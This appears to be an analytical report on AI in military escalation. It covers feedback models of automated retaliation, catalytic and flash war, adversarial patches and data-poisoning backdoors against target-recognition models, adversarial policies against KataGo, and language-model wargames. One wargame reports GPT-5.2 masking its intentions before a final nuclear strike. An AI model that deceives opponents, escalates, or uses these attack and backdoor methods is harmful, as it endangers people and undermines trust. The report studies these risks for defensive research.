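When two automated forces face each other, each reaction can provoke the next. Suppose side A answers every hostile act with one 1.5 times as strong, and side B answers with one 0.8 times as strong. Each full cycle then makes the responses 1.2 times as strong (1.5 × 0.8), even though B's rule is meant to de-escalate.

Suppose each cycle multiplies the response by 1.2 and people need 60 seconds to intervene. If a cycle takes 60 seconds, the response grows by a factor of 1.2 before they can stop it. If a cycle takes five seconds, twelve cycles fit into the same minute and the response grows by a factor of 1.2¹², or about 8.9.

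Now suppose A answers with only 1.1 times the force. The multiplier falls to 0.88, and after twelve cycles the response has shrunk to about a fifth of its original size. The exchange doesn't escalate, because each round gives the other side less to react to than the round before. Faster cycles now end the exchange sooner. It can still do damage, since its rounds add up to about eight times the first.

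If the multiplier is above one, the opponent needs only a single provocation, because the two sides will then keep escalating in response to each other. If it is below one, the opponent has to keep provoking them or find a way to raise the multiplier. For example, if false data made each of B's acts look 40% larger to A, the multiplier would rise from 0.88 to 1.23 and the stable pair of systems would become unstable.

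The multiplier of 1.2 is assumed, not measured, and real multipliers would not stay constant. They would fall as ammunition ran out, and might be higher for large acts than for small ones. Two sides exchanging missiles that take ten minutes to arrive cannot complete a cycle in five seconds, so the fast case better describes jamming, automated retaliation on computer networks, or drones fighting at close range.

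### Fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear alone could produce this kind of growth. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, which introduces the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to.

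In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) first tried a simple game in which peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack nothing, and falling victim to surprise −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20% for both, waiting is worth 0.64 and planning to attack a side that plans to wait is worth 0.4, so both wait. If the chance is 80% for both, attacking is worth 0.1 and waiting 0.04, so both attack. With these payoffs, the outcome changes when either side's chance passes 50%. Schelling concedes that below that level there is no "multiplier", meaning that the two sides' fears don't increase each other.

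Schelling's second model included feedback, which the game lacked. Each side has a warning system, and making it more sensitive catches more real attacks but also raises the chance of attacking by mistake. Each side watches the other's settings and adjusts its own. If one side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by a point, the other may respond by raising its own by some fraction of a point. The balance is stable when the product of the two reactions is below one, the same condition as in the model of two automated forces.

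Wilson traces this mathematics to the economic models on which Schelling trained in the 1940s, in which national income and spending adjust to each other. Each side in the model treats the other's current setting as fixed and never anticipates its next move. Generals would not normally behave this way, but the assumption describes simple software fairly well. Wilson also argues that later strategists used "stability" to justify policies they had already chosen. The condition shows what would make a pair of forces explosive, but it can't establish whether any real pair is explosive.

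In Schelling's model, both sides would often be safer with less sensitive warning systems, but they would struggle to enforce an agreement to reduce sensitivity. Sensitivity depends partly on how long a crew would wait to be sure, which inspectors can't learn by looking at a radar. A threshold in secret software would be just as hard to inspect. Schelling suggested that the richer side might instead pay to improve its adversary's warning system, although some improvements would make matters worse by encouraging more sensitive settings.

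### Automatic retaliation

Schelling also saw a use for automatic danger. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he imagines a "little black box" containing a roulette wheel, with a known chance each day of setting off total war until the enemy meets a demand. Because the owner cannot stop it, the enemy gains nothing by testing the owner's nerve. Schelling thought a more automatic mechanism might be less risky for this reason. The daily chance has to be small, or war may come before the enemy has time to comply.

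James Johnson's *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) applies this argument to AI. Perimetr, a Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation, resembles the black box, and some media reports claim that it now uses AI. Johnson accepts that such a machine could deter an attack by removing doubt about whether a leader would retaliate when retaliation could no longer save anyone. But Johnson expects it to add openings for data poisoning, spoofing and false-flag operations, in which an attacker poses as somebody else.

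Unlike a roulette wheel, which has no sensors and so cannot be provoked, a retaliation system has to detect an attack, and anyone who can imitate the evidence of an attack may be able to set it off. Its response is certain, which makes it a good deterrent against a deliberate attacker but also makes it predictable to a third party who would welcome the war.

### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party provokes between two others, after the chemical catalyst, which starts a reaction without being changed by it. They mainly feared that a small nuclear power would set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. Schelling credits the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns with an analysis of the problem in 1959, and *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) followed. The third party needs to act in a way that leaves it unclear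 who was responsible. Burns also considered warning systems that let each side see the other's radar display, which could help show that neither had attacked.

No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, as Johnson notes in Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, and many strategists considered the idea unworkable. Johnson's *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) argues that it is becoming more plausible because a provoker no longer needs a nuclear weapon or even physical access to one. In one fictional scenario, a group mounts a cyber operation against two rival states and makes each believe the other is responsible. In another, hackers break into one state's AI-assisted intelligence system and plant a faked video of the other state's generals planning a first strike. In a third, false satellite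 images and location data suggest that mobile missile launchers are moving.

Johnson's nearest real example is much milder. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister responded with a public threat on Twitter, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry exposed the report as fiction, and no military move was reported.

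A provoker can start a catalytic war only if the target believes the false evidence, blames the intended state and acts before checking, and that state then responds in kind. If each of these four steps had a one-in-three chance, all four would happen about once in 81 attempts. In a crisis the chances might rise together, because frightened leaders assume the worst and hurry. At two in three each, the plan would work about one time in five. These numbers are illustrative, and Johnson acknowledges that the wider argument about AI and nuclear escalation is mostly deductive, because there is so little evidence on nuclear escalation of any kind.

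### Flash war

A flash war can happen without a third party. The term comes from the 2010 "flash crash" in share prices. Defense One (2015) used it for the worst case, in which many malfunctioning autonomous systems spiral out of control and unintentionally escalate a crisis. In Scharre's version, the systems may each work as designed but still interact too fast for people to control.

Stock exchanges can halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such circuit breaker, and enemies cannot easily pause the fighting. In the feedback model, a circuit breaker would stop the two sides' reactions after a cycle or two, however large the multiplier. One side can build a limit into its own weapons, but an opponent who learns of it may wait until the weapons stop and then attack.

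Competition could push both sides towards shorter decision cycles. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America should respond if rivals' machines make worse decisions but make them faster. Scharre still thought that large-scale warfare beyond human control might be several decades away. Automated air defences have existed since at least the 1980s, but militaries have rarely used their automatic modes in combat. The idea of a flash war remains an inference from financial markets, where machines already trade with one another in milliseconds.

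*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) mocks war at machine speed as a prospect that will always be ten years away. That criticism is fair to old forecasts but a poor guide to newer systems. The American campaign against Iran in 2026 showed how fast software-assisted targeting has become, but it was not a flash war, because its pace did not come from two automated systems reacting to each other.

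### Speed that buys time

Faster machines can give people more time to check. Suppose a defender has 300 seconds before it must act, and spends 240 of them collecting reports and preparing a response. That leaves 60 seconds for the check, which is enough to finish it in 63% of cases. If software cuts this work to 60 seconds, the check has 240 seconds and finishes in 98% of cases. Scharre makes a similar case for some automation in nuclear warning. The benefit disappears if commanders use the saved time to act sooner.

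Speed can also reduce the temptation to strike first. A country that can reliably shoot down missiles after their launch, or retaliate after they land, has less reason to attack on suspicion. War on the Rocks (2022) suggests that long-endurance autonomous craft could make nuclear forces harder to destroy and so ease fears of a disarming first strike. But a rival may worry that the same fast weapons could attack as quickly as they defend. Schelling's test is whether a weapon makes waiting safer for both sides, as a fast interceptor may, unlike a fast first-strike missile.

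### How much leaders control

Schelling insisted in 1960 that decisions, not accidents, cause wars. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* likewise observes that wars often start because an aggressor expects a quick and fairly easy victory. On this view, the confidence AI gives a government is more dangerous than anything a weapons battery does by itself. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* adds that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook the larger process through which militaries use force, which offers many other chances to catch an error.

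In a workshop for the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, participants considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones and preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare. The study concluded that the target, the damage and the casualties matter more for escalation than whether a weapon uses AI. The workshop offers only modest support for this conclusion, because the participants were experts discussing a scenario and no automated system was reacting on their behalf. The study also expects shorter timelines to make miscalculation more likely.

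Leaders can deliberately lower the multiplier. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had avoided drastic alert measures during the Cuban missile crisis, perhaps to keep from making the crisis worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on human control over nuclear weapons. It also proposes an agreement on sharing information about autonomous military systems, modelled on one for incidents at sea. Neither agreement would stop conventional systems from reacting to each other before a leader heard about it.

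In those first minutes, leaders can rely only on the orders they gave beforehand. Scharre observes that a government can tell a human crew to defend itself but not start a war, and trust it to work out what that means. Older software needs explicit conditions, which an opponent can look for and meet. Newer AI systems may be able to interpret such an order, as Scharre allows, but their makers would still have to find out how the systems interpret it when an opponent is trying to provoke them.

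## Laboratory attacks on target recognition and its training data

The earlier calculations about decoys assumed how often a decoy fools a sensor. For trained models, researchers can measure this rate by showing a model thousands of altered images and counting its mistakes. Most of this work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a trained model misread them. The attack is data manipulation if an intruder alters an image file, but a deceptive signal if somebody prints an adversarial pattern and sticks it on a vehicle for a camera to photograph.

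### How tiny changes add up

An image classifier treats a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point, and combines them into a score for each possible label. Even a tiny picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 such numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by an invisible amount moves the score for "truck" up or down by 0.001. Random changes to all of them mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only about 0.06. An attacker who knows which direction lowers the score for each number can change them all that way and lower it by about 3. If the score for "truck" was originally 0.5 above the next highest, only the deliberate changes would be large enough to change the classifier's answer, though a person would still see a truck.

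Similar arithmetic helps explain transfer, in which an attack prepared on one model also works on another. Two models that learned the same job from similar pictures tend to rely on similar patterns. Suppose a second model responds in the same direction as the first to 60% of the numbers and in the opposite direction to the rest. The changes partly cancel out but still lower the score by about 0.6, which is enough for the attack to work. An attacker can therefore build a stand-in model, prepare the attack on it and use the result against a model they have never seen. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, so the example shows only the general idea.

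*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study, measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The team trained a small classifier on a public collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks, ships and dogs. It labelled 73% of them correctly. The team then attacked it with five different levels of knowledge, and could alter every pixel each time.

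| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's internal values | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing at random among ten equally common labels would be right 10% of the time, so even the ignorant attacker removed most of the classifier's value. Secrecy made a difference of only ten percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures may be so uniform that the attacker's stand-in closely resembled the classifier under attack. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. A real opponent's pictures could differ much more from the defender's than these blurred ones did.

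The team also tried two defences, and both reduced accuracy. One split the training data among three models and kept two in reserve in case an opponent stole the first. Each model then had less to learn from, and its accuracy under the ignorant attacker's attack was 10–12% instead of 18%. The other scrambled the pixels before classification, which made attacks much less effective but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

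Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, complain that researchers judge attacks more leniently than defences and often assume access that a real attacker would struggle to get. Many attacks on unfamiliar models involve sending many trial inputs and studying the answers, which a defender can easily notice. Sending trial images to a classified targeting system would be harder still, although an opponent who captured a drone might be able to test its model freely. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, add that an attacker already inside the network often has more practical options than calculating adversarial examples, such as changing the model directly.

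### Printed patterns seen from the air

To test whether such attacks work outdoors, the RAND team drove a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. In earlier tests, pasting patches into images on a computer had reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, the patches interfered with detection only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because from higher up the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. Even at lower heights, the patches did not necessarily hide the Jeep. In the team's examples from 100 feet, the software reported two objects instead of one.

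Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective" in their technical account of the trial, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. That verdict fits most of the footage, which the drone took from 400 feet. But the trial involved one vehicle and 22 videos, and the researchers made some assessments by eye. Their detectors were also poorly suited to the desert, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building.

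*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports much better results for the attacker. Woo and Lee had full access to the target, an older detector called YOLOv3, and tested a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof and long strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests the strips worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by an average of 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. With real cars filmed from about 40 metres up, the roof patch worked better, cutting confidence by 66–80%, while the strips cut it by 25% in one test and 57% in another. Woo and Lee suggest this is because the strips need exact positioning, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

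However, a detector whose confidence falls may still report the car if its confidence stays above the reporting threshold. The outdoor results also include no comparison with a random patch. In the digital tests, a random patch on the roof cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 20, so some of the outdoor effect may come from covering the roof. The caption to the outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the two papers may describe the same trial.

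Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared an adversarial decal with an ordinary one of the same size in simulated aerial images. They limited the adversarial decal to colours they had measured from a particular printer. Against four object detectors, which draw boxes around vehicles, it did at most 2.6 percentage points better than the ordinary decal. It did better against some models that mark which pixels belong to a vehicle. Against one of these, it succeeded 69% of the time from 19–30 metres, but only 4% from 50–63 metres.

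The researchers then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated the simulated heights. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs within that range. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decal that worked 12% of the time, the simulated rate the researchers use for comparison, would still fail all 21 times in about one such test in 15. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions, and the test used a detector, the kind of model that the decal had barely affected in simulation.

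| Test | Digital or simulated result | Result with printed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Patches on and near a Jeep (Zhang and colleagues) | Detection fell almost to zero | Interference below about 100 feet only |
| Roof patch (Woo and Lee) | Confidence fell by 73% | Fell by 66–80% from 40 metres and 25–79% from 60 metres |
| Ground strips (Woo and Lee) | Confidence fell by 86% | Fell by 25% and 57% from 40 metres |
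| Vehicle decal (Shrestha and colleagues) | 12% success from almost overhead | No successes in 21 pairs, on model vehicles |

### Why attacks usually weaken outdoors

The roof patch shows that an attack can still work after being printed, but most of these attacks did worse in the field. One reason is that a digital attack can be fitted exactly to a single picture. Shrestha and colleagues made a separate printable pattern for each of 24 simulated images, and all 24 succeeded. A single printable pattern designed to work for every vehicle, height and position succeeded on only 42% of the same images. The lower figure is more relevant because an opponent painting a truck cannot know which picture a drone will take.

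Distance removes the detail that a pattern depends on. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of the scene, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide, and any detail smaller than a pixel blurs into an average colour. A stronger lens would restore detail on both the decal and the vehicle. The decal's effect therefore depends on how many pixels the vehicle fills, and height matters mainly because it changes that number. RAND's team recommends software that can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels, since a patch of the same size would be too blurred to work at that resolution.

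The viewing angle also affects how often an attack works. Shrestha and colleagues' decal succeeded 29% of the time when the camera was within 10 degrees of directly overhead, and never when it was more than 60 degrees from overhead. Lighting made less difference, and the success rate stayed between 11% and 17% from morning to evening.

Bad weather is less clearly a problem for the attacker. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, simulated rain, fog and other effects cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 34 without a patch, but with a roof patch the score stayed at about 7. Woo and Lee conclude that training a patch for bad weather weakens it, because the patch then reduces the detector's confidence less. However, the weather-trained patches lowered the detector's accuracy slightly more.

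An attacker who does not know the defender's model cannot predict how well an attack developed on other models will work against it. Shrestha and colleagues used two models to prepare their decal, then tested it on others. It fooled one of those other models about 78% of the time and another about 2% of the time.

### Radar images and intercepted speech

Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from the echoes that a moving sensor collects, and works in darkness and through vegetation. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle. They added simulated echoes from corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that send radar back towards its source and appear as bright spots. With a one-foot reflector on each vehicle, the detector's accuracy score fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect.

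The team then retrained the detector on images containing reflectors, and the score recovered to 56. They consider reflectors a poor way to hide a vehicle because bright spots attract attention and may prompt the defender to send a camera. They expect that larger reflectors could hide a whole scene, but did not test this. Retraining works only against a trick the defender has noticed. The team estimates that a software update takes hours once someone has found an attack, but finding it may depend on luck and on how often people check.

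The RAND researchers also tested software that identifies speakers in intercepted speech. It was right 82% of the time on Mandarin recordings. An adversarial attack, which adds faint noise calculated to mislead software, reduced this to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and slightly lowering the sampling rate, which listeners would not notice, reduced it to 32%. On these figures, either of these simpler methods would serve an opponent better than an adversarial attack.

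However, the comparison is unfair to the adversarial attack, because its inventors designed it to fool software that transcribes speech. On a computer, it could fool such software every time. In one example, the software transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". When the team sent altered recordings over a radio, background noise ruined the effect. The team noted that newer attacks on speaker identification had worked through the air in 70–100% of tests, but typically in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker close to the microphone.

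### RAND's verdict on hiding, and the question it left open

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects were less dangerous to the US military than academic research implied. An attacker needs to know a lot about the model, or build a close substitute, and then has to keep a suitable pattern in view of a camera whose position the attacker does not control. The team estimated that a patch might need to be as large as a football field to work against aircraft flying high and far away, so only a fairly stationary target could use one. Ordinary methods of concealment are often cheaper and more effective.

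The estimate about football fields has little bearing on small drones that fly at tens of metres, the heights at which printed roof patches have worked. The team is also too optimistic for the defender in calculating that, even if a patch hid a vehicle in 99% of video frames, the software would still spot it about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to follow it. The calculation assumes that the patch's success in one frame is independent of its success in the next. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in many, and the software could lose the vehicle for much longer.

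The study did not cover intruders who alter data after a sensor has recorded it, because the team reasoned that anyone with that much access could do more destructive things. The team also left deception by false positives for later work, although they acknowledged in their scenario that an opponent could use decoys to overwhelm the people who check the software's reports.

The 3.3-second calculation has different implications for false alarms. An object that fooled the software in only 1% of frames would almost always fail as camouflage, but as a decoy it could raise a false alarm every few seconds. Software that waits for several detections before reporting a target would block most of these false alarms. In RAND's scenario, people review only what the software has detected, so they may catch a false positive but never see a false negative. Telling them to be more sceptical of the software's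 alarms would not help them find targets it had missed.

### Several sensors at once

Zhang and colleagues expected sensor fusion to defeat most attacks, because a printed pattern that misleads a camera will not fool a radar. This is plausible and fits the earlier calculation, in which a second sensor with different weaknesses removed most decoy alarms. But they relied on technical reasoning and an accident investigation, and did not attack a system with several sensors.

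In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the woman at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict in time that she would cross the car's path. According to RAND's analysis, a majority vote among the sensor systems would not have saved her, because two of the three failed to recognise her correctly.

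The team recommends that such software keep a continuous record of each object, regardless of its current label. No opponent was involved in the crash, so it shows only that combining sensors badly can waste good information. But it suggests that an opponent would not always have to fool every sensor, because making the sensors disagree might be enough if the system is carelessly designed.

### Hidden triggers in training data

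The most worrying form of data poisoning uses false examples to teach a model to respond to a hidden trigger. Smith and Ingram describe an experiment in which a model learned to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square on them. Such a model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary tests may not reveal the problem.

Military developers are exposed to poisoning because they often start from public images or from models trained by others. The web text used to train language models carries a similar risk. Tampering can also remain dormant. Smith and Ingram cite research in which harmful behaviour appeared only after developers compressed a model, as they often do to run it on a small device.

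In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested data poisoning on detectors for military vehicles. They collected 1,456 public images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. They put a small patch in some of the training images and relabelled the objects in those images as military trucks. If the attack worked, the detector would later mistake other vehicles for military trucks whenever the patch appeared.

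The attack needed a great deal of false data. With 20% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. This maximum rose to 39% with 30% poisoned and 52% with 40% poisoned. Poisoning 40% also lowered the detector's score on clean images from 94 to 72, a drop its developers would probably notice. The method's inventors, also poisoning 30%, had reached success rates of 49% and 76% on two collections of everyday images.

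It is also unclear whether the trigger caused these errors. The poisoned detectors often mistook other vehicles for trucks without a patch, sometimes as often as with one. The wrong labels may simply have made the detectors bad at recognising vehicles, which would still be successful sabotage but much easier to discover than a hidden trigger.

The researchers then built a tool, AutoDetect, to find poisoned images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. This one was trained on ordinary photographs, so it reconstructs artificial patches badly. AutoDetect finds the worst-reconstructed area of each image and flags the image if the error there is unusually large. Given one poisoned and one clean image from the military dataset, it ranks the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. It needed only 99 clean images to establish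 a normal level of error for that dataset.

AutoDetect performs poorly on small patches. On everyday images, its standard version did no better than chance when the patch was 10 pixels wide. In Liezenga and colleagues' own attack tests with 30% of the images poisoned, a 10-pixel patch produced the best result, 39%, although they doubt that such small patches would do much harm.

They also warn about subtler attacks that leave the labels correct. These attacks already work on simple image classifiers with less poisoned data, and they would be harder to spot if someone adapted them to detectors. The experiments used only digital patches, and most of the images showed vehicles from the ground, so the results give an early indication of the risk but do not measure it for an operational system.

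### A cardboard box and a fir tree

It may be possible to fool a trained model without any calculation. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre retells a story from an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, about software for detecting approaching people. Engineers spent six days training it with a group of US Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two moved forward under a cardboard box, giggling, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The software detected none of them.

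The software had been trained to recognize people walking, and nothing in its training data resembled a moving box. A human guard would never have seen attackers hide under a cardboard box either, but would have known that boxes do not normally move. The Marines did not need access to the model or a substitute model to practice on, because they only had to guess what the training had left out.

This was an informal test of one experimental system, and the published account is second-hand. The engineers could presumably have stopped these tricks from working by adding boxes and somersaults to the training data. An opponent could then try something else, and the defenders would not know in advance which examples to add.

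### DARPA's tests

DARPA's first large programme on the problem, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began around 2020 and focused on defences and tools for testing them. It helped fund the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library that IBM created. Eykholt and colleagues examined the library's 31 defences against altered inputs and found that every one either filters inputs or tries to make the model more resistant. They argue that researchers should pay more attention to protecting the surrounding system, for example by detecting an attacker's early attempts to study the model.

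A newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test whole systems. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. Elsewhere, DARPA writes that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk to systems in service is largely unknown.

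SABER uses a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in battlefield conditions. The first round lasts nine months and includes four exercises, with tests on uncrewed ground vehicles, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics specialists. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the organisers will vary how much the attackers know about their target. The red team will combine computer intrusion with physical methods, and it will have to consider cameras and lidar together on the ground vehicle, and ordinary and thermal cameras together on the aircraft.

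These exercises could therefore measure how much secrecy and multiple sensors protect a complete machine, which RAND's experiments could not do. The results may take some time. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract that includes taking part in field tests.

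## Simulated conflicts with game-playing programs and language models

An opponent can also defeat software that receives accurate data, by behaving in a way that draws it into a mistake. Researchers call this an adversarial policy. A player learns how to make a strong program blunder by playing against it repeatedly. The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them.

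### How a weak player beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and picks each move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could give the copy any position and see which moves it favoured, but they could not inspect its internal values. When the attacking program planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacking program started with random play against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

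The first attack tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule against passing too early, and the attack lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the patched version. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays much better than any human. Training the new attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

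Extra search gave KataGo only partial protection. The attacker still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million steps per move and 72% when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Each figure comes from only 50 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring, so an operator who trusted that estimate would have had no reason to step in.

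The attacking program lost to human amateurs, so it must have been exploiting a specific gap in KataGo's play. People could exploit the gap too, because the attack relied on a general idea rather than an exact sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs. The attacking program itself did less well against other programs, winning only 6% of games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, because it was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

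### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working, but after more training the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions that had trained on such positions for longer. As defences of their own, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds and built a Go program around a different kind of neural network. Ring attacks beat that program as well.

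| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% | Not given here |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

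The defences made attacks less reliable when KataGo searched deeply. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, so similar that a human who could stop one could stop the others. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never explore strategies those copies would not use. A military that tests its software only against its own tactics could have the same problem.

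### Why this resembles a provoked response

These games are the closest laboratory parallel to a provoked response. The attacker made only legal moves and falsified nothing. KataGo had exact information about the board and lost through its own replies. The experiments also cover every step from hostile input to harmful action, although the only harm was a lost game.

The attacker had advantages that an enemy would struggle to get: unlimited practice against an exact copy of its target, fixed rules, and no consequences for losing. A real opponent may get only a few attempts against a system that changes between them. But the human victories suggest that an opponent could learn a trick on one system and use it on another.

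### Language models in command

A crisis has no final score, so it is harder to tell when a language model has blundered in one. Most experiments put models in charge of states and record how far they escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, one of five models, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2.0, ran eight invented nations for 14 days, and the researchers repeated each simulation ten times. All five models escalated at first, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that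 the models could be more aggressive. Both studies used models that are now obsolete.

Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera's peaceful starting scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to see whether simple changes would reduce escalation. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score was 6.4 without changes. Minimizing the randomness of the model's choices cut it to 3.3. Telling the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut it to 2.8, a fall of 57%. The researchers tested only one model, with ten runs per condition, and did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave in to every demand could have received a low score.

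Elbaum and Panter take the result as reassuring. But if fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve escalation, an opponent who could insert 50 words of their own might be able to increase it. The study did not test this.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed work on newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures may overstate actual use because they also count players that skipped tactical use and went straight to the higher step of threatening a strategic strike. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

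GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of games without one. The deadline limited the number of turns and did not give the model less time to reason, so these results don't support the claim that speed makes things worse. Payne also acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines had different plots.

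A player in these games could build up a misleading record, which comes close to exploitation. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, sometimes announcing stronger action than it took, and then chose a large nuclear attack on the last turn. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing that record. This resembles the "pacification" of Soviet theory, though GPT-5.2 might have changed course because of the approaching deadline, without any plan to deceive.

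The second is a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. The player knew this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks were accidents of this kind, which occurred after it had chosen extreme steps. An enemy able to cause such an accident could start a war that neither side had chosen. But both attacks came on the final turn, so the games do not show whether the other side would have believed an explanation.

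Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of long games. They collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios, and varied which country the model was advising. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models recommended these options most often when advising North Korea.

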